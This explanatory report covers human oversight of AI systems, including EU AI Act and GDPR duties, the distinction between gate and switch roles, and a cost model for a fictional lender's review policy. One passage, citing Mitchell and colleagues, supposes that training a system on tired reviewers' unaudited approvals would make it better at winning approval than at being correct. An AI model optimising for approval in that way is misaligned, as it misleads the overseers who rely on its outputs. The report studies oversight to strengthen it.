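# Human oversight of AI systems: legal duties, working protocols and learning from review

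## What human oversight is and the forms it takes

Human oversight of an AI system is the assigned work of monitoring the system and intervening when necessary to reduce the risks of its use. The people who do this work include a radiologist who checks the findings a program has marked on a brain scan, a bank employee who can reverse a program's refusal of a loan, and an operator who watches a fleet of warehouse robots and can halt them. The problem is older than present-day AI, and researchers have studied for decades how people supervise automation in aircraft, nuclear plants and factories. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 made human oversight compulsory for high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring and credit scoring. The Act attaches its strictest duties short of prohibition to these systems.

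### Monitoring, intervening and less harm

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight by two activities, monitoring and intervening. Twenty researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law developed the definition after a seminar in 2025. Monitoring means observing what the system does and comparing it with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. Intervening means acting when the comparison reveals a risk, by correcting an output, halting the process, passing the case to someone else or having the system retrained. Oversight requires both, because people need enough information to know when to act and the power to do so. The work also has to be deliberate, so an organisation must assign it to particular people and train them for it.

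Gaube and colleagues measure the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood or severity of harm, not by the number of people employed or approvals signed. They distinguish three levels of ambition. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of what it can do. Error detection is more demanding because the person must find inadequate outputs while the system appears to be working. The most demanding is synergy, where the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

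A reviewer checks an AI system's individual outputs, and an override is the reviewer's decision to replace or reject one. Overrides can also be wrong, so two rates are needed to describe a reviewer's performance. The catch rate (H) is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and the false override rate (F) is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overrides. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output, can lower the catch rate. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes it as people accepting a system's suggestions even when those are wrong. Oversight is nominal when it exists on paper but reduces no harm because the reviewer lacks the means, time or incentive to intervene.

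The Act divides responsibility between the provider and the deployer of an AI system, both defined in the European Commission's official online copy of *Article 3*. The provider builds the system, or commissions someone else to build it, and then markets it or brings it into use under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. If a bank buys a credit-scoring system from a software company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the bank instead builds the system for its own use, under its own name, it is both.

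### A lender with 600 errors a month

A fictional lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month, and an AI system recommends approval or refusal for each. Of these recommendations, 600 are wrong under the lender's written credit rules. The system marks 2,000 cases as uncertain.

| Cases | Applications | Wrong recommendations | Share wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Marked as uncertain | 2,000 | 400 | 20% |
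| Not marked | 8,000 | 200 | 2.5% |
| All | 10,000 | 600 | 6% |

A marked recommendation is thus eight times as likely to be wrong as an unmarked one. Still, 1,600 of the marked recommendations are right, and a third of all the errors sit among cases about which the system signalled no doubt. (A real lender would not know these totals. It would have to estimate them, which takes work of its own.)

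### A gate or a switch

Most descriptions of oversight place a person "in" or "on" the loop, but different professions mean different things by these terms. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the spatial terms with the causal question of whether the output would take effect if the person did nothing.

A person is in the loop if the system would not produce effective outputs without a human contribution. Baum and Laux compare this person to a gate. A person is on the loop if the system produces effective outputs by default, but the person can prevent, change or override them. They compare this person to a switch, which can redirect a process that runs anyway.

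A system that needs human approval can look the same on screen as one that only allows a veto. Baum and Laux illustrate the difference with a scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. The scale treats this as one more step towards machine authority, but it changes what happens if the human is away. The level 5 computer does nothing until she returns and approves, while the level 6 computer acts when the time runs out.

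The lender could combine both arrangements by requiring an employee's signature on each of the 2,000 marked recommendations and letting the other 8,000 take effect unless someone steps in. If the employees stopped work for the month, the marked applicants would wait, and the 200 errors in the unmarked group would go through.

A person whose approval every output needs is a gate, even if she signs every recommendation unread. For this reason, Baum and Laux hold that human oversight proper is always a switch role. Their overseer is someone systematically prepared to monitor the process and in a position to intervene in it, so as to reduce its risks substantially. They concede that "substantially" is hard to pin down, since nobody has a ground truth for what is safe enough. On their account, a gate is part of the process that somebody ought to be overseeing.

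Common usage is looser. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists approval of each decision as the strongest of three models of oversight, though it acknowledges that approval degrades into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. The disagreement seems less serious than it might appear, because Baum and Laux are classifying roles, and a person can hold more than one. A loan officer who must sign, but who reads the file first and is free to refuse, both supplies the required signature and checks the system. The distinction matters most in an audit, because an auditor can tell from two thousand signatures that approval was required, but not whether anyone was monitoring the system.

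Baum and Laux use a partly automated car to show how one person can hold both roles. The driver is a gate for the choice of destination, because the car cannot set or change it without her. Once under way, the car drives itself and reroutes around traffic, but she can take over if it malfunctions, which makes her a switch for the driving. Combining the roles has a drawback, because taking part in a process can make a person lose the critical distance that oversight needs and exposes her to automation bias, though it also keeps her engaged and familiar with the process. Where no second person is available on the spot, Baum and Laux suggest placing an independent overseer at another level of the organisation, or designing the system to reveal any disagreement between the operator's judgement and an independent benchmark.

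### When the switch can act

A person on the loop may act at three different times. In synchronous oversight, she follows the system as it runs and can intervene before an output takes effect, however long the delay. If the lender holds back a day's decisions until an employee has gone through them in the evening, the oversight is still synchronous, because she can stop any of them.

In asynchronous oversight, people review a system's outputs after they have taken effect. For example, a reviewer might read a week's logs, find a pattern of wrongly refused applications and have the system adjusted. The adjustment helps future applicants, but it comes after that week's refusal letters have been sent.

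Anticipatory oversight sets limits before the system runs. The lender might bar the system from refusing any application above a certain sum without a person's involvement. Baum and Laux distinguish such limits from ordinary design if they govern a live process, they fit a particular deployment, and the person who set them can inspect how the system behaves and revise them. The car's emergency braking happens too fast for a driver to correct, but she has some control over it if she can adjust its sensitivity beforehand and change the setting later. The popular label "over the loop" combines anticipatory and asynchronous oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains it as setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance.

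Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) studied asynchronous oversight closely in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. For three months they followed eight tutors on a university statistics course, where 159 students discussed exercises with an AI learning assistant. Each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week and wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. Nobody could have read all 2,493 interactions as they happened, and reviewing afterwards let the tutors skip most of them. But for the first two months, a tutor who found a bad answer could not use the review tool to reach the student who had received it. The feedback changed the assistant once, in week 9, when the researchers condensed its recurring themes into new standing instructions (shorter explanations of context, hints that gave less away). Even after that, tutors remained unsure whether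 their reviews made any difference. A study of eight tutors on one course cannot show how common this uncertainty is, but it is a natural result of the arrangement.

### Three layers

Reviewers cannot detect some failures by examining any single case, so Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. They apply these layers to a hospital where an AI tool reads head CT scans. The tool flags suspected bleeding, gives a probability and moves urgent scans up the radiologist's worklist.

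Real-time oversight concerns the current patient. The reporting radiologist compares the AI tool's flag with the image, earlier scans and the clinical picture, and overrides it when she disagrees. She may ask a colleague for a second opinion or alert the stroke team.

In systemic oversight, senior radiologists, safety staff and the system's designers review results across many patients. They examine patterns of false alarms and missed findings, clusters of overrides, and changes that follow a software update. They might discover that the tool does worse for one group of patients, which no radiologist could infer from a single scan. They can also intervene on a larger scale, by recalibrating or retraining the model, restricting the tool to certain patients, or suspending it.

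Compliance oversight checks whether the hospital and the vendor are meeting their legal and contractual obligations. Compliance officers and regulators use audits and adverse event reports, and can order retraining, restrict the tool's use or withdraw its certification. Gaube and colleagues' general description says this layer monitors in real time, but in their radiology example it relies on periodic audits and incident notifications, which seems closer to how such offices work.

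The layers depend on one another for information. A radiologist who keeps overriding the same kind of false alarm can protect her own patients but cannot repair the model, and unless she reports the pattern, the people who could repair it may take weeks to notice. Layers can also resolve the difficulty with the car driver, since someone at the systemic or compliance layer can provide the independence that a frontline operator lacks.

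### The control loop and the learning loop

The word "loop" can refer to a process for correcting the present case or one for changing the system. In the first, called a control loop, a reviewer examines the recommendation, judges the risk, decides, and intervenes if necessary. The second, called a learning loop, starts with review records, which store what the system proposed, what the reviewer saw and decided, and why. The system is changed based on these records, and reviewers then check what it produces.

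Computer scientists use the term "human in the loop" for people in different roles. Baum and Laux mention an annotator who labels the examples a learning system is most uncertain about, and a manager who can override a hiring recommendation. The annotator may do excellent work without protecting job applicants.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) base an objection on this difference. The title, modelled on "greenwashing", refers to talk of human involvement that makes a system look safer than anyone has shown it to be. They accept that learning from human feedback is a real loop, because the feedback alters the machine's later behaviour. But they regard it as an extension of training, and "learning loops are not designed to provide oversight". The decision systems now in use apply what they learned earlier, so a lender that cites its feedback form as its safeguard has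 not shown how it protects the next applicant.

They also doubt that decision systems contain a control loop. In a remotely operated robot, sensors send information to the operator, instructions go out to the motors, and the sensors register the result. When a lender sends an applicant a loan decision, no information about the result routinely comes back. Gaube and colleagues, by contrast, model oversight as a loop in which overseers monitor, assess, decide, intervene, and then monitor the altered situation. Both views can be right, because an organisation can build a return path. The hospital has one if its safety team looks at discrepancy reports after restricting the tool. The lender has none until someone checks the outcomes of the cases that reviewers overrode and those they let pass.

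A single process could provide both oversight and material for improving the system. Suppose the lender's employees label last year's recommendations for retraining. For their work to count as oversight, the lender would have to let them review decisions before they take effect, and give them the authority, time and information to override them. If employees already override live cases, the lender needs to record their decisions and reasons, and someone with power over the system has to change it and test the result. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes a similar design. Human corrections go into a memory that steers later outputs within hours without changing the model. Once enough corrections have accumulated, they are used to update the model. Each update remains traceable to particular human decisions, and a quality check rejects updates that make the system worse. The proposal leaves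 the question of how many corrections are enough to future work.

Reviewers also need a common standard of error. The tutors whom Faas and colleagues studied did not have one, and they asked for guidance after noticing that their feedback was contradictory. The teaching team, or whoever is responsible for the system, had to decide what the assistant should do, because no interface could settle that.

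The reviews also need checking before anyone trains a system on them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a tired overseer may approve fluent but poor outputs, and that training on those approvals as evidence of success would make the system better at winning approval. They have not measured this risk. They accept such training as part of oversight only if someone audits the approvals against independent measures of oversight quality. If the lender's employees approve all 2,000 marked recommendations without scrutiny, 400 errors will reach applicants this month, and training on the unaudited approvals will then treat the same 400 as examples of correct decisions.

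## What the EU AI Act requires, and of whom

A lender whose employees approve 2,000 recommendations without reading them may breach the EU AI Act, although no article explicitly forbids this. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign suitable people to do so and to act on what they find. Articles 12 and 13 require logs and instructions for use, which both parties need. For credit scoring and hiring, these duties begin on 2 December 2027.

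### Why a signature does not remove the duties

An AI system can be high-risk through product law, if it is a product such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. It can also be high-risk because of its use. The uses listed in Annex III of the Act include recruitment, education and assessing creditworthiness, so the list covers the lender's system.

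Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the lender could not get its system off the list by having an employee sign every recommendation, even though the system would then only advise. Data Protection Report (2026) quotes the draft as saying that a provider cannot reclassify a system as low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reads the draft the same way for hiring. A system's class depends on the influence it actually has on the decision, so having a human formally decide last will not necessarily change that class.

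Human involvement can still matter in borderline cases. Article 6(3) exempts some systems with uses listed in Annex III from high-risk classification, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, prepare for a human assessment or improve work a human has already finished. According to Data Protection Report, the type of human involvement may help a provider show that its system fits one of these descriptions, though the Commission wants the exemptions read narrowly. A program that sorts incoming loan applications by type might qualify. The lender's system could not, because the exemption excludes any system that profiles people, and assessing a person's creditworthiness from her data is profiling.

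A system's risk class depends on the purpose its provider intends, and the Commission's draft treats the provider's sales material as evidence of that purpose. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not help a provider whose advertising promotes them.

The European Commission published its draft guidelines on classification on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reported that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission had promised a final version by the end of the year. In mid-November, Legal 500 still called the guidelines a draft. They cover only classification, and the Commission intends to issue others on the Act's requirements. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

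### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text as of 27 July 2026, marks no changes from that year's amendments to the Act. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers must therefore meet this duty before the first customer uses the system. A diligent customer cannot make up for a system that doesn't show overseers what they need to see, and even thorough testing before release does not replace oversight during use.

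Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This applies to both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Oversight is meant especially for risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy, so a provider cannot use a human reviewer to justify a less accurate system.

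Under paragraph 3, the measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The provider must identify the measures, and can build them into the system where technically feasible, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In the lender's case, the provider might build in the mark for uncertain cases and a control for overriding a recommendation, and specify that a trained employee should read every marked file. If the provider specified nothing, the lender would have good reason to ask why before buying.

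Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable the overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and to detect and deal with anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, especially where the system informs or recommends decisions that people take;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
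- intervene in the system's operation or halt it in a safe state, with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Understanding, awareness and interpretation are part of what Gaube and colleagues call monitoring. Overriding an output and stopping the system are both interventions, but on different scales. An employee who can reverse one refusal may have no power to halt a system that has begun refusing everyone from one postcode, and Article 14 requires the provider to make both possible. The provider also has to consider what "safe" means after a stop. For a loan system, it presumably means that pending applications wait for an employee, since refusing them all would harm the applicants.

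The duty on automation bias is weaker than it first appears. A warning on the screen might be enough to keep overseers aware of the bias, and paragraph 4 does not require the provider to find out whether that awareness makes them rely on the system any less.

These four paragraphs do not require anyone to approve each output. In Baum and Laux's terms, Article 14 requires a switch but not a gate. The lender could let its 8,000 unmarked recommendations take effect by default, as long as its overseers could still override or reverse any of them.

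### Two people for a face in the crowd

Paragraph 5 is the exception. It applies to remote biometric identification systems, which identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing biometric data, such as a face on camera, with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

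Much of the protection comes from having the two people verify the result separately, because a second person who merely countersigns adds little. However, the Act requires little proof that they did so. Under Recital 73, in the Act's explanatory preamble, one of the two can be the system's operator, and an automatic log of both verifications could be enough.

The requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the Act's most concrete oversight rule may not apply where a mistake would harm the person most.

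### What the deployer receives from the provider

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that state the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances in which it may create risks. The instructions must also describe the oversight measures under Article 14, including any technical aids for interpreting the output, and, where relevant, explain how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs.

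The lender should therefore learn from the instructions roughly how often the system errs, but it may not learn how often reviewers notice the errors. Article 13 requires accuracy figures for the system and a description of the oversight measures, but not the share of errors that reviewers catch. A provider could report 94% accuracy, which matches the lender's 600 errors in 10,000, and describe human review without giving any figures for it.

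Article 12 requires that the system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk, and must support monitoring by the deployer and, after sale, by the provider under Article 72. The article does not list particular fields for most systems, but it does for remote biometric identification, including the identity of the people who verified each match.

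The logs that Article 12 requires are not review records, because a system could log every recommendation and every click on "approve" without storing what the employee looked at or why she agreed. If the lender wants to learn from its reviewers' reasons, it has to collect those too.

### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to take measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the instructions. The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support".

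A deployer can meet some of these conditions and not others. An employee who knows the credit rules but has never learned where the system tends to go wrong lacks training. If she needs her manager's permission to reverse a refusal, she lacks authority. If her quota leaves her thirty seconds for each file, she arguably lacks support, although the article does not mention time. Article 26 lets the deployer organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's measures. It does not set the number of reviewers or limit how many cases each may handle.

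The deployer must monitor the system's operation using the provider's instructions and pass relevant information to the provider. Where it controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces the Act) without undue delay. This duty is separate from overriding individual outputs. If a lender's reviewer overrides fifty similar refusals, this helps those applicants, but the lender as an organisation now has reason to ask whether it should still be running the system.

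After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Act's definition of a serious incident, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes a malfunction that leads, even indirectly, to a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights. A fault that made the lender's system refuse applicants because of their ethnic origin could therefore count, even if nobody was physically hurt.

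Deployers must keep the automatically generated logs that they control for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes or helps to make decisions about people, deployers must tell those people that they are subject to it. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

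If EU financial law already regulates a financial institution's internal governance, complying with those rules counts as fulfilling the monitoring duty, and the institution keeps its logs with its other regulatory documents. But it must still assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support that Article 26 requires.

A deployer can also become a provider and take on the design duties in addition to its own. According to the Commission's draft guidelines, this happens if the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A lender that bought a general-purpose chatbot and used it to judge loan applicants would itself be responsible for meeting Article 14.

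### When the duties begin and what a breach can cost

The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for Annex III systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), published on 20 November, gives the same dates and points out that they are fixed. An earlier approach to postponement might have tied them to when technical standards became available, but legislators did not adopt it, so a company that waits for the standards may find the duties in force before it is ready.

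A high-risk system that reached the market or entered service before its application date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the lender's system is in use by November 2027 and its design stays the same, the duties described here may never apply to it. For systems intended for public authorities, however, the Commission's draft guidelines say providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

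Under Article 99, a provider that breaches its duties on high-risk systems, or a deployer that breaches Article 26, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion could thus be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. The often-quoted maximum of €35 million or 7% of turnover applies to prohibited practices, such as social scoring.

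National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcement, and their arrangements differ. In Germany, the financial supervisor BaFin oversees AI in regulated financial services, while the Federal Network Agency has the central role for other sectors, according to *AI In HR*. Italy has gone beyond fines. Under a decree in force since 30 September 2026, it can be a crime to omit the human oversight or technical safeguards required for a high-risk system, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*.

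### A standard still in draft

A provider that wants to know what "effectively" means in practice would normally look to a harmonised standard, which standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once a reference to the standard appears in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement.

The standards for high-risk AI are late. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that the Commission requested them from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, and that the two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) responded with exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed texts. A year later, only one standard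 had appeared. It covers the provider's quality management and, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes, gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 only.

A separate draft standard, prEN 18229-3, covers human oversight. The German standards institute, DIN, published it in August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and DIN's public comment period closed on 7 October. The draft's table of contents divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by alerts, and continuous monitoring. It lists separate clauses for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and others on how quickly a person must react, overload, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Another clause covers the independence of reviewers in remote biometric identification.

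The draft standard has separate headings for awareness of automation bias and testing for it, which bears directly on the weak point in Article 14. A requirement to test would go further than the wording of the Act, because a provider could give all the right warnings and still fail the test. The final standard may differ.

The process has drawn criticism too. In European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho addressed the Commission about the organisations that write the standards. Openness matters more here than it would for the dimensions of a plug, since these organisations are helping to decide how much protection a loan applicant gets. (A copy of the German edition of the oversight draft costs upwards of €105.)

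Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued a series of guides to the Act's requirements, including one on human oversight that providers can consult until the standard is ready. The guide shows how a supervisor approaches Article 14, but it is not binding, and following it creates no presumption of conformity.

### The same signature under data protection law

Even before 2027, the lender is subject to a legal rule on human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human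 intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" allows the simple defence that an employee took the final decision. The Court of Justice limited that defence in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023. A woman had failed to get a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. When she asked about the data behind her score, SCHUFA gave her the score and an outline of the method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, took the decisions.

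The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judges were also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation of the score, and the bank would usually be unable to give one.

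Baum and Laux's distinction between a gate and a switch suggests that a required signature might satisfy the GDPR but fail the AI Act. A decision that cannot take effect without a human contribution does not look "solely" automated, so Article 22 of the GDPR seems not to apply. Article 14 of the AI Act concerns people's ability to monitor and correct a system, and a signature does not show that they can do either.

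The claim is wrong if the employee signs without reading. The EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines in 2018 under which a controller (the organisation that decides how and why to process the data) cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The oversight has to be meaningful, and the person doing it needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. SCHUFA also supports this view, because the Court looked at how scores affected decisions in practice and not only at who formally took them. If employees approved all 2,000 marked recommendations unread, the lender would therefore be at legal risk under both laws.

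The claim is right when a conscientious employee signs off on the output of a badly designed system. Suppose she reads every marked file, weighs the evidence and approves or refuses as she sees fit. The decision is hers, and Article 22 probably does not apply to it. But if the provider never explained where the system is unreliable and built no way to halt it, the system may still fall short of Article 14, however careful she is.

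Conversely, oversight that meets Article 14 can still leave decisions solely automated under the GDPR, which may matter more to the lender. Its 8,000 unmarked recommendations take effect unless someone steps in. Even if the overseers have every ability in Article 14 and use it well, no person takes part in most of those decisions. The lender therefore needs one of the GDPR's exceptions for them, and usually a way for refused applicants to reach a human afterwards.

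The GDPR provisions around Article 22 may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on simpler data protection rules on 21 October. The package would amend the GDPR, and talks will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

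### Can anyone enforce "effectively"?

Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system effectively, but the Act doesn't say how to measure effectiveness. Suppose two lenders use the same system, with the same manual, training course and override button, and each month their reviewers see the same 400 wrong recommendations among the marked cases. One lender's reviewers catch 60 of them (H = 15%) and the other's catch 320 (H = 80%). The two lenders' paperwork could be identical, and the Act sets no minimum catch rate that would make one lender compliant and the other not.

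There are reasons to doubt enforcement besides the missing number. Article 14 concerns what the provider has enabled, so a provider whose customers approve everything can reply that they had the means to refuse. It can also cite the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate". The deployer can point to its freedom to organise its own resources. When oversight fails, each can plausibly blame the other, and an authority has to work out whether the reviewers missed the errors because the interface hid them or because the shift was too long.

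However, the law often relies on terms that set no numerical threshold. The GDPR requires "appropriate" security measures without listing them, and in 2020 the British data protection authority fined British Airways £20 million for falling short. Article 14 also gives an authority more to apply than the word "effectively". Paragraph 2 states the purpose of oversight, which is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a measure that does not reduce them is hard to describe as effective. Over-reliance might also count as "reasonably foreseeable misuse". If the instructions tell employees to read the file, signing without reading it is a departure that any designer could predict, and the provider would then have to account for it in the design. No court has yet settled this reading.

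The comparison with data security is imperfect. A large data breach tends to come to light, so the investigation starts from a known failure, but a wrongly refused applicant and the lender may never learn that the recommendation was wrong. An authority could therefore inspect the files of both lenders in the example without finding out which one catches the errors. To find out, it would have to ask for a test of the reviewers or an independent check of a sample of their decisions.

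The most obvious failures therefore seem enforceable under the Act as it stands. An authority does not need a target catch rate to object to a system without an override, or to reviewers without training or authority. The SCHUFA judgment also suggests that courts are willing to consider how often people depart from a score in practice. Enforcement is harder when the required measures are in place and reviewers still miss most of the errors. The outcome then depends largely on whether the final standard requires providers to test oversight and whether authorities ask deployers for results. Whichever way the dispute goes, a lender that can already show its reviewers' catch rate is in a better position than one that can show only their signatures.

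### Duties outside the EU

Other jurisdictions require human involvement at different points. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, sorts decisions into four levels of impact and requires a human to make the final decision at the two highest. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires businesses that offer high-impact AI to provide for human management and supervision of it, along with risk management and user protection. California's privacy regulations come closest to defining what counts as human involvement. Their rules on automated decisions bind businesses from January 2027 and apply where technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. To show human involvement, a business needs a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has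 the authority to change the decision.

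## Deciding which outputs a person reviews

Article 14 does not specify which of the lender's 10,000 monthly recommendations an employee should read before they take effect. The lender could choose all of them, those on the largest loans, the 2,000 that the system marks as uncertain, a random sample, or some combination. Employees have limited time, and reviewers introduce some errors while correcting others. If the lender's reviewers override 60% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the correct ones, reviewing all 10,000 will leave more errors than reviewing none.

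### When a review is worth its cost

Take a single application. Let p be the chance that the system's recommendation is wrong, L the loss from an error, and c the cost of a review. If the recommendation is wrong, the reviewer overrides it with probability H, the catch rate, and saves L. If it is right, she overrides it with probability F, the false override rate, and causes an error that costs L. The expected gain from the review is therefore pHL − (1 − p)FL. The review pays when this gain exceeds c, or, after dividing by L, when

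pH − (1 − p)F > c/L.

Solving for p gives the error probability above which a review is worthwhile:

p > (c/L + F) / (H + F).

Suppose a review takes 15 minutes and an employee costs 40 euros an hour, so c is 10 euros. Suppose also that an error costs 500 euros, H = 0.6 and F = 0.05. These two rates are illustrative, and measured rates vary widely between tasks. The threshold is then 0.07/0.65, or about 11%. The error rate is 20% among marked recommendations, well above the threshold, and 2.5% among unmarked ones, well below it.

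Most of this threshold comes from the reviewer's own mistakes, not her salary. If reviews cost nothing, the threshold would still be 0.05/0.65, or 7.7%. The lender's recommendations are wrong 6% of the time, so reviewing a file picked at random does harm on average, even if the review is free.

The rule assumes that overriding a wrong recommendation corrects the error. That holds when the only choices are approval and refusal, but a reviewer who sets an interest rate could replace one wrong figure with another. The rule also uses the same L for every error. A wrong approval costs the lender money, while much of the loss from a wrong refusal falls on the applicant. If the lender counted only its own losses, L for a wrong refusal might be close to zero, and a lender following the rule would never review refusals. Since Article 14 is meant to protect the applicant, L should include the applicant's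 loss, although any figure for it is a judgement.

### The lender's options compared

The table applies these rates to one month of applications. The total cost is 10 euros for each review plus 500 euros for each error that remains.

| Policy | Reviews | Errors caught | Errors created | Errors remaining | Total cost (euros) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 600 | 300,000 |
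| Random sample | 2,000 | 72 | 94 | 622 | 331,000 |
| Marked as uncertain | 2,000 | 240 | 80 | 440 | 240,000 |
| Everything | 10,000 | 360 | 470 | 710 | 455,000 |

Reviewing only the marked cases is the one option that leaves fewer errors than no review. Reviewers catch 240 of the 400 errors in that group and wrongly change 80 of its 1,600 correct recommendations, which leaves 440 errors across all 10,000 files. If they also review the other 8,000 files, they catch another 120 errors but create another 390.

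Selecting by stakes helps little if the size of a loan is unrelated to the chance of an error. The 2,000 largest loans would then contain about 120 errors, like any other 2,000. Reviewers would again catch 72 errors and create 94, a net increase of 22, but now on the largest loans. A higher loss per error (L) lowers the threshold only slightly, because it raises the cost of the errors reviewers create as well as the value of those they catch. At 5,000 euros per error, the threshold is 8%, and it stays above 7.7% however large the loss.

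Stakes matter more if the lender guards against false overrides. Suppose a second employee checks every override of an unmarked recommendation, at 50 euros per check, and always decides correctly. The first reviewer overrides about 6.4% of these recommendations, so the second check adds roughly 3.20 euros to the average review. Since the first reviewer catches an error in 1.5% of the files, reviewing an unmarked case pays when an error would cost more than about 880 euros. The lender could therefore assign one reviewer to every marked case and use this stricter procedure for unmarked cases where an error would do unusual damage.

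### If the reviewers' rates change

These totals assume that H and F stay constant, but both probably vary with which files the reviewers read and how many they read. Marked cases may be hard for people for the same reason that they are hard for the system, which would lower H. The mark might also make reviewers more wary, which could raise both rates. A team reading 10,000 files instead of 2,000 will presumably read each one faster.

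The case for reviewing the marked files still holds if F or H changes moderately. With F at 5%, it holds as long as H is above 30%, and with H at 60%, it holds as long as F is below 12.5%. It fails for a lender whose reviewers catch only 60 of the 400 errors. At the same false override rate, they would create 80 new errors, and the lender would end the month with 620, which is 20 more than with no reviewers.

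The case against reviewing all the unmarked files is stronger. Even if the reviewers never overrode a correct recommendation, catching 60% of the errors in a group where 2.5% of recommendations are wrong would save 7.50 euros a file, less than the 10 euros each review costs.

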